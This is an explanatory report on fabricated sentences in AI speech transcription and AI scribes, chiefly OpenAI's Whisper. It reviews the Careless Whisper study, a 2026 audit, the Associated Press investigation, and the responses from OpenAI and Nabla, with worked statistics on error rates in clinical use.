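# Fabricated text in AI speech transcription of medical and official records

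## How does speech become a medical or official record?

Speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text. Doctors have dictated to it for years, and courts, employers and prison authorities also use it. A newer product, the AI scribe, records a whole consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note that goes into the patient's file. Clinicians welcome it because typing notes takes time away from patients. Most of the text it produces is accurate, but occasionally it includes a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. Researchers call this hallucination. A plainer name is fabricated text, meaning words in a transcript or note that correspond to nothing in the recording.

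The steps between the conversation and the file, and what is kept from each step, determine whether a fabricated sentence reaches the record and whether anyone can later show that it is false.

### From the conversation to the file

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research on AI scribes, describes five steps between a medical conversation and the official record. A microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition converts the recording into a transcript, a language model drafts a note from the transcript, the clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the approved version enters the patient's electronic record.

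At the start of the appointment, the doctor tells the patient that a tool will record them and take notes. In England, the doctor need not ask for explicit consent, though the patient may refuse, according to NHS England's March 2026 guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. The recording then includes everything the microphone picks up, including pauses, typing and the voice of anyone who came with the patient. Some products process the sound before they transcribe it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests that organisations choosing a product ask suppliers whether the software filters out background noise or removes long silences. The audio matters more than anything produced later because it is the only direct evidence of what anyone said.

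Speech recognition turns that audio into a transcript, a word-for-word text that usually shows who spoke each line. Clinicians treat the transcript as a working document. In the nurses' version of the AI scribe Dragon Copilot, only the nurse who made the recording can see the transcript, and only during that shift, according to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs*. The transcript does not become part of the patient's chart.

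Next, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) rewrites the transcript as a note, often under the headings of a template. Unlike a transcript, a good note leaves out most of what was said, so the model has to select what matters clinically. It can safely omit the patient's remarks about the car park, but if it omits the blood she coughed up on Tuesday, she may get the wrong treatment. In one comparison of products that O'Kane and colleagues cite, the draft for a 15-minute consultation took about a minute. The same transcript can also be used to produce a referral letter, a letter to the patient and a set of clinical codes, so one wrong sentence can end up in several documents. Some products also let the model draw on the patient's existing record. A line in the draft that matches nothing in the conversation may therefore come from an older entry, and a reviewer has to rule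 that out before calling it invented.

By this point two programs have processed the patient's words, and either can introduce something she never said. In this design the language model works from the transcript without access to the audio. If the speech recogniser has added a sentence, the language model treats it as part of the conversation and may summarise it accurately. If the transcript is right but the note is wrong, the language model made the error. Finding out which program failed requires comparing the note, the transcript and the audio.

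The doctor then reads, corrects and approves the draft, a step called the sign-off. NHS England expects this check every time, before anything enters the record, and holds the person using the tool accountable for the result. In their review, O'Kane and colleagues describe a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, and they describe the clinician's role as shifting from author to editor.

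Finally, the approved text goes into the electronic record, either through a direct connection or by copy and paste. Copying and pasting can put the right note in the wrong patient's file. NHS England advises that organisations could delete the recording and the transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they still need them to monitor the tool. It also suggests that doctors tell patients the recording will be deleted once the doctor has checked the notes.

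Suppliers differ in how long they keep recordings. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* gives a limit of 90 days for audio and transcripts, and 180 days for dictation. The company's page for nurses states both that Microsoft does not keep audio files after processing and that it keeps audio for up to 90 days. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft keeps a copy that nurses cannot play, which would leave them unable to check a doubtful entry against the audio. The highlighting and source view that help with checking also disappear once the nurse files the entry.

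Official records are made in a similar way, but people may rely on the transcript itself rather than a note written from it. If a language model does turn an interview into a report, an official signs off on it, as a doctor would with a note. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists court reporting and job interviews alongside healthcare as settings where transcription errors can do direct harm. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) also includes recorded prison calls.

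### What Whisper is

*Careless Whisper* studies Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in September 2022. OpenAI published the trained model and its code, so a developer can download the model, run it on an ordinary laptop and build a product with it.

Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced Whisper in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). They report training it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet, compared with about 1,000 hours in a typical academic collection of transcribed speech. They couldn't check that many transcripts by hand, so they relied mostly on automatic filters. For example, the filters removed transcripts that were entirely in capitals or had no commas, because another machine had probably produced them. The team accepted lower-quality transcripts in order to get more of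 them, and the resulting model was accurate even on kinds of recording it hadn't been specifically trained on. Whisper's decoder is the part of the model that writes the text, one piece at a time.

The figure of 680,000 hours applies to the 2022 models. OpenAI has since released newer versions, and other organisations have released open models that make fewer errors in the languages they cover, but Whisper remains popular. Zolkepli (2026) reports in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that one version, whisper-large-v3, is downloaded roughly 4.6 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, compared with 568,000 for the nearest open rival. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because automated systems can fetch the same file repeatedly and a single copy can serve a product with thousands of customers, but these effects are unlikely to account for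 an eightfold gap.

Zolkepli attributes Whisper's continued use to its language support and licence rather than its accuracy. The model covers 99 languages, while its strongest rivals cover 25, and it copes when a speaker changes language mid-sentence. Its licence allows commercial use. Developers have also trained other speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults can appear in products that do not carry its name.

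### Mishearing, omission and fabricated text

A mishearing replaces a spoken word with one that sounds similar. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violins" being transcribed as "orchestra violence".

An omission leaves out something a speaker said. Short answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" are often omitted, according to the research that O'Kane and colleagues review. If the doctor asks the patient with the cough whether she is still taking her tablets, and the software drops her "uh-uh", the transcript contains the question but no reply.

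Fabricated text adds words that nobody said. Mei and colleagues quote a speaker who talked about falling ill with "a fairly serious strain of viral something" and stopped there. Whisper's transcript added "I took Hyperactivated Antibiotics". No such drug exists, and the speaker had not mentioned any drug.

Two of these errors can occur within seconds of each other. In one clip from Koenecke and colleagues, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter", which is slightly wrong but recognisably the same instruction, and then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." When the researchers ran the clip again a month later, the first sentence was unchanged, but the invented one was now about dipping sticks in egg wash.

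The researchers argue for treating fabricated text separately because readers can't correct it the way they can correct a misheard word. Anyone who reads "orchestra violence" can see that something is wrong, say the phrase aloud and work out that the word should be "violins", because the two words sound alike. An added sentence doesn't correspond to anything the speaker said. It is usually grammatical and often suits the topic, so a reader who has only the page has no reason to question it.

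That contrast holds for the typical case, though some mishearings are just as hard to spot. Dentists write LR6 for the first permanent molar on the lower right and LL6 for the one on the lower left. O'Kane and colleagues warn that the two sound alike, especially in a noisy surgery, and that the surrounding words give little help in telling them apart. LL6 therefore looks plausible in a note even if the dentist said LR6. In a test of ten speech recognition systems on narrated orthodontic records, one system turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into a minimum of ten minutes. The reviewers count this as a hallucination. The case is borderline because the error replaces words instead of adding a sentence, but "ten minutes" sounds nothing like "16 hours", so a reader could not work out the original from the sound.

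### Word error rate

Developers and buyers usually compare speech recognisers by a single number, the word error rate. To calculate it, somebody first makes a reference transcript, a careful human transcript of the same recording, and then compares the machine's version with it word by word. Mei and colleagues give the standard formula:

Word error rate = (S + I + D) / N

S, I and D are the numbers of substituted, inserted and deleted words, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. A perfect transcript scores zero. Professional human transcribers score around 6%, by the benchmark that O'Kane and colleagues use.

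Suppose the visit about the cough contains 1,500 spoken words, and the software gets 60 of them wrong: 40 substituted, 15 deleted and 5 inserted. The error rate is 60 / 1,500, or 4.0%. Now suppose the software also writes a sentence that nobody spoke: "The hospital put me on warfarin after my operation." Warfarin is a blood thinner that interacts badly with many other medicines, so a doctor who believes that sentence may prescribe differently. Its nine words raise the total to 69 errors and the error rate to 69 / 1,500, or 4.6%.

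By this measure, the transcript with the fabricated mention of warfarin still scores better than the human professionals. If the supplier's next update corrects nine trivial errors elsewhere in the transcript, the error rate falls back to 4.0%, even though the mention of warfarin remains.

The error rate can mislead because it counts every wrong word equally, whatever the word means. Mei and colleagues give the example of a two-word phrase, "the metrics". A transcript that reads "metrics" and one that reads "the mets" both have an error rate of 50%, though only the first keeps the meaning. The rate also depends on the length of the recording. In the clip about bread and peanut butter, the speaker said six words, and Whisper substituted two and inserted nine, which gives 11 / 6, or 183%. The rate can pass 100% because there is no limit to how many words software can insert. Nine invented words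 greatly raise the rate in a clip of a few seconds, but they barely change it in a consultation of ordinary length.

The error rate also depends on the recording and on how errors are counted. Zolkepli measured 3.5% for whisper-large-v3 on LibriSpeech, a standard test set of English speech, and 31.8% on real Malaysian speech. Researchers normally tidy both transcripts before counting, for example by removing "um" and false starts, and what they remove can change which product scores better. On recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage, Mei and colleagues found that Whisper scored better than Amazon's service after light tidying and worse after thorough tidying.

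Counting only the inserted words does not measure fabricated text well, even though fabricated text consists of insertions. If a speaker stutters and the software writes the repeated word more often than the reference transcript does, the count rises although the meaning has not changed. Researchers who study fabricated text therefore measure the share of recordings whose transcripts contain any of it. A person has to read the suspicious transcripts one by one because, as Mei and colleagues note, no automatic method yet finds the invented passages consistently.

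## What did the 2024 study of Whisper measure?

The most often quoted figure about fabricated text, that it appears in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts, comes from *Careless Whisper*. For this study, Koenecke and colleagues ran thousands of short recordings through the software and looked for sentences that nobody had spoken. What the figure means depends on how they divided the recordings and searched the transcripts.

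### Thirteen thousand short clips

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who do not. Interviewers give everyone similar prompts, asking them to talk about their lives, describe a series of pictures or retell a fairy tale such as Cinderella. The team used the archive's human transcripts as reference transcripts. The archive licenses the recordings for research only, so OpenAI is unlikely to have trained Whisper on them.

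The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people in the United States into 13,140 clips, each roughly a sentence long. Of these, 7,805 came from control speakers and 5,335 from speakers with aphasia. The average clip lasted 10 seconds. People with aphasia tend to speak more slowly, so their clips averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, compared with 7.8 seconds and 16 words for the control group. The researchers ran each clip through OpenAI's online Whisper service with the default settings, except that they set the language to English.

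The researchers ran each clip through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, to find invented text without checking every transcript by hand. They had noticed that Whisper usually transcribes real speech the same way each time, but that its invented text changes, as it did in the clip about bread and peanut butter. A program selected the clips whose two transcripts differed by more than a single word or word fragment and in which Whisper had written more than the speaker said. The researchers then reviewed those clips themselves.

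The researchers confirmed fabricated text in 187 clips, or 1.4% of the total. It appeared in both runs for 125 of those clips and in only one run for the other 62, making 312 affected transcripts. That is 1.2% of the 26,280 transcripts from the two runs. Later papers, such as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), round this to about 1%.

This rate is per clip of about ten seconds, not per conversation. The 187 affected clips came from 40 hours of speech, or about one every 13 minutes. That figure is not a reliable estimate for a doctor's appointment, because an AI scribe records continuous conversation rather than isolated sentences, and cutting speech into clips may itself affect the result. In a later experiment, Mei and colleagues found that Whisper invented more text when a recording stopped in mid-sentence.

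### What Whisper added

The researchers read the 312 transcripts and sorted the fabricated text by content. They judged it harmful in 38% of the transcripts. In 19%, it contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. In 13%, it made false associations, such as invented names, relationships or illnesses. In 8%, it claimed a false authority, for example by imitating a video presenter. These three figures add up to more than 38% because some transcripts belonged to more than one group.

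One speaker said "the boy was going to, I'm not sure exactly, take the umbrella." Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added several sentences, including "he didn't have a terror knife so he killed a number of people". Another speaker described a girl asking her father to get little Fluffy down from a tree, and Whisper added "The others sat next to her and fondled her." For the same words it also produced "That's my daughter", an invented relationship. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation that helped to fund the study, gives an example in which a speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady" and Whisper added "um, which were Black".

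Some fabrications would be hard to spot in a medical file. When a speaker mentioned "three guys who take care of me", Whisper added names and roles: "Mike was the PI, Coleman the PA". A reader of a care record could easily take Mike and Coleman for members of staff. Later in the same transcript, Whisper wrote that the speaker was in charge of some inmates, which might make the reader suspicious.

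The false-authority examples look more like the end of an online video. After "Cinderella danced with the prince and", Whisper wrote "Thank you for watching!" Koenecke and colleagues report another example, from a 2025 summary of the study. A patient described going home after a first treatment and returning monthly for more, and the transcript then referred readers to the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency.

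"Harmful" here describes the content of the invented text. Nobody used these transcripts to make a decision, so the study could not measure injury to anyone. The 38% figure applies only to transcripts that contained invented text. Of all 26,280 transcripts, about 119, or one in 220, contained harmful invented text.

The other 62% included many repetitions. One speaker described Cinderella arriving at the ball in the prettiest of dresses, and Whisper added a sentence in which she arrived in it again. The researchers note that such repetition can leave the meaning intact. They also reasonably counted the invented baking instructions as harmless, but an equally fluent addition to a patient's instructions for taking tablets might be harmful.

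### The gap between speakers with and without aphasia

Whisper added text to 92 of the 5,335 clips from speakers with aphasia (1.7%) and 95 of the 7,805 clips from control speakers (1.2%), a difference of about five clips per thousand. The researchers report a p-value of 0.019, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur in about two of every hundred such studies if aphasia made no difference.

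That figure probably makes the gap look more certain than it is. It matches a simple comparison of the two percentages, which treats all 13,140 clips as independent even though each person supplied about 30 on average. A few people whose voices or recordings were especially hard for Whisper to transcribe could account for much of the gap.

The gap remained when the researchers matched speakers on characteristics such as age, gender and education. In the 6,046 clips left after matching, the rates were 1.82% for speakers with aphasia and 1.16% for those without.

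The researchers also tried a stricter match, which added speaking speed and the share of each clip without speech. This left 2,352 clips, with rates of about 2% and 0.6% in the two groups. (The paper prints these as 0.02% and 0.006%, which must be a mistake, because 0.02% of 2,352 clips is less than one clip.) The gap grew, although it should have shrunk if pauses fully explained it, because the two groups now paused equally. The numbers are small, however, at roughly 24 affected clips against 7.

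### Do pauses cause the inventions?

Koenecke and colleagues suggested that Whisper invents text when a speaker pauses, because it then receives background noise instead of speech. To test this, they used a separate program to mark the parts of each recording that contain speech, a method called voice activity detection. They then calculated how much of each clip was non-vocal, meaning that the program detected no voice or only a very faint one.

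Pauses and other non-vocal stretches made up 41% of the audio from people with aphasia, compared with 15% for the control group. The difference between clips with and without fabricated text was much smaller.

| Average non-vocal share of the clip | Clips with fabricated text | Other clips |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers with aphasia | 42.4% | 40.6% |
| Control speakers | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| All speakers | 29% | 26% |

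More than half of the gap in the bottom row, which looks like the best evidence for the theory, comes from who was speaking. People with aphasia supplied 49% of the affected clips and 40% of the others. Because they pause more, their larger share would raise the average silence in the affected clips to about 28% even if pauses had no effect within either group. Among speakers in the same group, the affected clips were less than two percentage points more silent than the rest.

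The difference is larger when measured in seconds. Clips with fabricated text contained an average of 5.3 seconds without speech, compared with 3.5 seconds for the others. But clips with more seconds of silence are usually longer overall, which gives Whisper more chances to make errors.

The researchers tried to separate these influences with logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds of fabricated text while the other features stay the same. The estimates depended on which features the model included. With speaking speed included, each extra second without speech raised the odds by about 7%, and having aphasia raised them by 87%. When the researchers replaced speaking speed with the number of words spoken, the increase for silence fell to 5%. The increase for aphasia fell to 34% and was no longer statistically significant.

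The results also depend on whether silence is measured in seconds or as a share of the clip. The share had a significant effect across all the clips with full information about the speaker, but not once the researchers matched the speakers. The matched estimate was only slightly smaller, though, and the sample was little more than half the size. The number of words was a more consistent predictor, and clips with more words were more likely to contain invented text.

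These results support a modest link between pauses and fabricated text. They do not establish that pauses cause the fabrication, partly because the researchers measured how much of a clip was silent but did not check whether the invented words fell in the silent part. Later papers tend to repeat the finding without these qualifications. Zolkepli, for example, reports that speakers with longer pauses had higher rates of fabricated text and concludes that the problem affects some speakers more than others. That difference between speakers is well supported, but the role of pauses in it is less clear.

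In February 2024, Mei and colleagues tested the cause more directly by altering recordings and seeing what changed. They transcribed 241 clips from AphasiaBank, each in its original form and in seven altered versions. Of the 1,928 transcripts, 150 (7.8%) contained fabricated text.

Neither ten seconds of silence at the start of a clip nor one second of white noise at the start or in the middle significantly increased the number of inventions. The number did rise significantly when white noise or loud real-life noise ran throughout the clip, or when the clip was cut off before the speaker had finished. In the shortened clips, Whisper typically added only a word or two, as if to complete the sentence, so the 7.8% includes much smaller inventions than the one about the man with the terror knife.

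This counts against the theory about pauses but does not refute it. Silence before someone starts talking may affect Whisper differently from silence between words, and OpenAI had by then added a way to skip silent stretches. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański et al., 2025) reports separate experiments in which both the position and the length of non-speech sound around speech made a difference.

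### What the count leaves out

The 187 clips are a minimum, because the search could find invented text only if it differed between the April and May transcripts. If Whisper added exactly the same words both times, the transcripts matched and the program did not flag the clip. Stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" seem the most likely to recur word for word, so the study may undercount them in particular.

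The program also skipped any transcript that was not longer than the reference transcript. If Whisper dropped eight spoken words and invented six others, the transcript became shorter and was not reviewed. In a medical record, that error would be worse than a simple addition because it replaces what the patient said with something false.

Whisper sometimes produced text in other languages even though Koenecke and colleagues had set it to English. They also left this text out of their count, because separating correct transcriptions from invented text would have taken more resources. In one case, the speaker had switched to Ukrainian and Whisper transcribed the words correctly. Another transcript switched to Chinese, repeated the same phrase several times and ended with the characters for "thanks for watching".

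These omissions make the true rate for these recordings higher than 1.4%. The study gives no way to estimate how much the rate might differ in a clinic. The interviews followed a standard set of questions, 390 of the 437 participants were white, and each clip was meant to contain one person's answer. A consultation has at least two voices, as well as drug names, interruptions and someone typing. Any of these differences could change the rate.

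### The December 2023 rerun

In December 2023 the researchers ran the 187 clips through Whisper again, and 12 of them, 9 from speakers with aphasia and 3 from control speakers, still produced fabricated text. In the spring, an average of 156 of the clips had failed per run. Some improvement was likely because the team had chosen clips that had already failed and the fabrications varied from run to run, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers attribute it to changes OpenAI made to Whisper in late November.

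The team also took a random sample of 250 clips from the full collection, because rerunning the clips that had already failed could not reveal new failures. Whisper's transcript of one sampled clip contained fabricated text that had not appeared in either spring run. The speaker had mentioned two people by name, and Whisper added "why would my friends pair them up to go see Dorothy Maxwell".

The sample of 250 clips is too small to show that the overall rate fell from 1.4%, even though only one clip (0.4%) produced a new failure. Most of the clips came from speakers with aphasia, and at the spring rates about four of the 250 would have contained fabricated text. Even if the true rate were 2%, a sample of this size would sometimes contain only one case. The rerun shows that OpenAI had fixed most of the known failures, but the new overall rate is uncertain.

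### Why the other companies scored zero

The researchers also gave the 187 clips to speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. They found no comparable invented text in their transcripts, which makes Whisper look uniquely unreliable.

However, the team had selected those 187 clips because Whisper failed on them. Another system might fail on different clips, and nobody had searched the other 12,953 for its mistakes. Whisper might have done well on clips selected because Amazon's system failed on them. A test by Nabla, an AI scribe company, has the same problem because it used the same clips.

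The sample is also too small to show much about any one company's product. Even if the 187 clips had been chosen at random, a product that invented text in 1.6% of clips, a higher rate than Whisper's, would have about a 5% chance of inventing none. Five other companies' products transcribed the clips without inventing text, so the recordings don't make invented text unavoidable, but this result doesn't establish how often those products invent text in other recordings.

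### The 2026 audit of six systems

In 2026, the same five researchers published a broader comparison (Mei et al.) of Whisper and the same five competitors, again using AphasiaBank. The transcripts date from the first two weeks of October 2023, before the December rerun and the updates that preceded it. The comparison is a useful second look at the 2023 software, but it cannot show how any current version performs.

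This time the clips were longer, because the researchers kept everything a person said between two of the interviewer's turns, up to four minutes. That gave them 4,342 clips from speakers with aphasia and 1,843 from control speakers. They scored every transcript on several measures of how far it departed from the reference transcript and selected the 1,198 most extreme files, rather than running each clip twice as before. If a passage looked invented, they listened to the audio and counted it only when no sound in the recording could explain the words.

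They found 56 Whisper transcripts with fabricated text, or 0.9%, and they too describe this as a minimum. In 35 of them, Whisper had written in a language other than English. Another 16 contained video captions or website text, 4 contained repeated phrases and 2 continued the speaker's sentence in a plausible way. (The total is 57, presumably because one transcript fits two descriptions.)

The 2024 study left out invented text in other languages, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 2026 audit's 0.9%, although the figures are close. Without those cases, the audit has about 21, or 0.3%. Its most common inventions, such as an unexplained paragraph of Chinese, would also be easy for most doctors to notice before signing a note. Plausible continuations are the greater danger to a record, and the audit found only two.

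The gap between the groups was much wider than before. Speakers with aphasia accounted for 53 of the 56 cases. Their rate was 1.2%, compared with 0.2% for control speakers. The way the researchers chose files for review may have exaggerated the gap. All six systems made more ordinary errors on speech affected by aphasia, so more of those files would have had extreme scores. Control speakers also averaged 100 words per clip, compared with 27 for speakers with aphasia, so an invented sentence changed a control clip's score less and was more likely to escape review.

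The same problem affects the audit's evidence on pauses. In its regression, which accounted for several clips coming from one person, fabricated text was markedly more likely in clips with a larger non-vocal share or more background noise. This result is stronger than the one from 2024. But pauses and noise also raise the word error rate, so the researchers were more likely to read those clips.

Whisper tied with Rev AI for the lowest word error rate in the audit on control speakers, at 6%, but it was the only system in which the researchers found fabricated text. They spot-checked the other systems' most suspicious transcripts, which is fairer than testing those systems only on Whisper's known failures but can miss rare fabrications.

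## What was reported about hospitals in 2024, and how did the companies answer?

The recordings in both studies were research interviews, but by 2024 thousands of clinicians were using software built on Whisper to write up real appointments. The Associated Press, a US news agency, drew public attention to this on 26 October when it published the investigation *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). Burke and Schellmann had interviewed more than a dozen software engineers, developers and researchers about fabricated text in Whisper's transcripts.

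Hilke Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper* with four others, and the Pulitzer Center helped fund both the study and the news story, so the story is not independent confirmation of the study. The news story added the developers' own experiences and details of how hospitals were using the software.

### The developers' figures

Three people gave figures far above the study's 1.4%. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found fabricated text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, before he tried to improve the model. A machine learning engineer found it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts. A developer found it in nearly all of the 26,000 transcripts he had made.

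These figures are easier to reconcile with the study than they look. Koenecke and colleagues counted clips of about ten seconds, while the developers seem to have counted whole recordings, and a long recording gives Whisper many more chances to invent something. If r is the chance of fabricated text in one clip, and each clip is independent of the others, then for a recording as long as n clips:

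Chance of at least one fabrication = 1 − (1 − r)^n

At the study's rate of 1.4% per ten seconds, the chance that a transcript contains at least one fabrication reaches 50% for a recording of about 8 minutes, 80% at 19 minutes and 95% at 35 minutes. Public meetings often last an hour or more. If the Michigan researcher's recordings were an hour long, finding fabrications in eight of ten transcripts would imply a rate of 0.45% per ten seconds, about a third of the study's.

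This arithmetic shows only that the figures could all be right. Burke and Schellmann do not give the length of the recordings or explain how the developers checked the transcripts. One person could hardly have compared 26,000 transcripts with the audio, so the third developer probably relied on a sample or an automatic search.

Researchers told the reporters that the study's 1.4% rate would lead to tens of thousands of faulty transcripts over millions of recordings. That is correct if every recording is a ten-second clip, since 1.4% of a million is 14,000. For recordings as long as a medical appointment, the same rate would produce far more faulty transcripts.

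### Nabla and the hospitals

The medical part of the investigation is mainly about Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States. Its AI scribe uses a version of Whisper that the company trained further on medical language. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, including the Mankato Clinic in Minnesota and Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits.

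Martin Raison, Nabla's chief technology officer, told the reporters that the tool erases the original audio for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI that February over concerns about the company's direction, said erasing the audio was worrying if nobody double-checked the transcripts. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," he said.

Burke and Schellmann gave no example of fabricated text in a real patient's chart. They explained that it is hard to know how AI transcripts affect patients because consultations are confidential. Their closest example, the invented drug "hyperactivated antibiotics", came from the research recordings. They showed that a widely used medical product relied on a model known to invent text, and that the product deleted the best evidence for checking its transcripts. It remained unknown whether the product had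 ever put an invented sentence into a patient's file.

### The chance of fabricated text in one visit

Without examples from real charts, the study's rates give a rough idea of what unmodified Whisper might do in a clinic. A 15-minute visit is as long as 90 ten-second clips, and putting 90 into the formula gives very different answers depending on which of the study's rates is used.

| Rate per clip | Source of the rate | Chance of any fabricated text in a 15-minute visit |
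|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 187 of 13,140 clips, spring 2023 | 72% |
| 0.4% | 1 new failure in a random sample of 250 clips, December 2023 | 30% |
| 0.09% | 12 repeat failures, divided by all 13,140 clips, December 2023 | 8% |

The top row is slightly too high for a single transcription, because the study's rate per run was 1.2%, which gives a 66% chance. For fabrications that the researchers classed as harmful, the chance is about one in three.

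The bottom row is a lower bound because it is calculated as if none of the other 12,953 clips would have failed in December, although one in the random sample did. The middle row avoids that assumption but is based on a single failure, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

All three rows assume that fabrications are independent, so one early in a visit doesn't make another more likely later. In practice they probably cluster, because the software has more trouble with some voices and rooms. If a fifth of visits had a rate of 7% per clip and the rest had none, the average would still be 1.4%. But only about 20% of visits would contain fabricated text, typically several pieces each.

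The table also assumes that rates from research interviews carry over to clinics, which nobody has shown. They might not, because Whisper processes sound in windows of up to 30 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, the documentation page for a newer version of the model. A 15-minute visit therefore fills about 30 windows. If the risk depends on the number of windows rather than seconds, a rate of 1.4% gives about a 34% chance of fabricated text per visit, instead of 72%.

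The language model that writes the note may leave out an invented sentence from the transcript, or the clinician may delete it.

### OpenAI's warnings

OpenAI had advised against this kind of use before the investigation appeared. In its documentation for the downloadable model, it recommends "against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where inaccurate text can lead to seriously wrong outcomes. It says that the output may include text nobody spoke, and strongly recommends that developers test the model in their own setting before using it. It also concedes that it can't restrict people to the intended uses of a model after releasing it.

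After the story appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company continually studies how to reduce fabricated text and uses feedback in its updates. Saunders thought the problem looked solvable if OpenAI was willing to prioritize it.

OpenAI gave a fuller answer to the trade publication Healthcare IT News. In *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, Fox quotes a spokesperson who said that customers who send audio to OpenAI's servers must follow its usage policies, which prohibit using Whisper in "certain high-stakes decision-making contexts". OpenAI only makes recommendations to people who download the model.

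Nabla is in the second group because it trained its own version of the open model. Hint Health, which Fox also mentions, is in the first. In 2023 it added OpenAI's hosted Whisper service to its app so that doctors could record and transcribe consultations.

It is unclear whether the prohibition covers an AI scribe, even for hosted customers, because the software writes text while a doctor makes the decisions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the automation of high-stakes medical actions "without human review". A scribe whose drafts a doctor must approve appears to satisfy that rule. Protection against fabricated text then depends on how carefully the doctor reads the drafts.

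### Nabla's reply

Two days after the investigation appeared, Nabla (2024) published a defence of its product. The company mainly argued that critics were judging its product by the faults of a different model. It had spent three years and $5 million collecting 7,000 hours of audio from medical visits, annotating it by hand and using it to train its own version of Whisper. It said that many of its changes were specifically meant to suppress fabricated text.

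Nabla also said that the transcript never goes directly into the patient's record and that its software checks the note. The software splits the note into single facts and uses a language model to check whether the transcript or the patient's existing record supports each one. It accepts only facts for which it finds definitive proof. Professional medical scribes also evaluate each new version of the model that writes the notes.

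The clinician who saw the patient then reviews the draft. Nabla argued that the review happens soon after the visit, when the clinician remembers it as well as if they were writing the note from scratch. Users can report mistakes in the app, and the company monitors how they edit their notes. Over two years it had processed 9 million visits and received feedback from nearly 10,000 physicians. It said some had reported transcription errors, but "hallucination has never been reported as a significant issue".

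Nabla also said that clinicians could choose to have it store the recording of a particular visit instead of erasing it, if their employer allowed this and the patient agreed. The company said that storing every recording by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved.

Nabla said that 45,000 clinicians and more than 85 healthcare organisations used its product, which were higher figures than those in the news story. The reporters may have had older numbers, or Nabla's count of organisations may include more than health systems.

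On 30 October, Nabla (2024) added a test of its speech recogniser on the 187 clips in which the researchers had found fabricated text. Different reviewers compared the results with the reference transcripts in three separate passes and found no fabricated text. The company concluded that its model was "immune to the specific issues" in the study.

Nabla's central point is sound, because further training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so Whisper's failure rate can't be assumed to apply to every product made from it. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a newsletter from an organisation that shares security information among healthcare providers, also warned against assuming that Nabla's product had the same problem.

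Nabla's *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023) describes a system in which Microsoft's Azure service produced the live transcript and Nabla's own model then made a second pass. The company could choose between the two versions, or use its own model's version only where it detected a medical term. If Nabla still used this system in 2024, some of the text in its "Whisper-based" transcripts came from Azure.

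### Testing the reply

Nabla's result on the 187 clips is weaker than it sounds, because Whisper itself failed on only 12 of them in the December 2023 rerun, ten months before Nabla's test. Whisper without Nabla's changes would therefore have passed on the other 175. Nabla's version failed on none, which suggests that it improved on the original for those recordings, but the five rival products in the study had no failures on those clips either.

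Even if Nabla had picked the clips at random from its own customers' recordings, there would have been too few to establish a rate for medical visits. As with the rival products, a score of zero is compatible with a rate as high as 1.6% per clip, which would mean a 77% chance of fabricated text in a 15-minute visit.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one visit in a hundred contains fabricated text, a company would need to test about 27,000 random ten-second clips, or around 75 hours of audio, and find no fabrication in any of them. This again assumes that clips are independent. Nabla had 7,000 hours of medical conversations with human transcripts, so it could have run such a test on recordings it had kept out of the training data.

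Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test Nabla ran. In October 2024, the company said it was working to publish the code and would update the post. In May 2026, the post still included that promise but no link to the code.

The company's later figures concern accuracy in general. Nabla's *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation* (2024), a white paper from December of that year, gives results on one of its internal test sets:

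| Speech recogniser | Word error rate | Share of spoken medical terms in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla | 11.8% | 97.1% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.7% | 91.1% |
| Google's medical model | 21.7% | 89.4% |

Nabla's model clearly did best on this test, but neither column measures fabricated text. The second column shows the percentage of spoken medical terms that appear in the transcript, so a transcript that contains all of them plus an invented prescription for warfarin would score 100%.

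In October, Nabla wrote that it splits "each note produced" into facts and checks them. Its December white paper described the same procedure as a way of evaluating new versions during development, typically on about 400 past visits that clinicians had agreed to share. Nabla may do both, but the white paper doesn't describe a check on every patient's note before the doctor sees it. Either way, the procedure compares the note with the transcript, so it can catch only what the language model invented.

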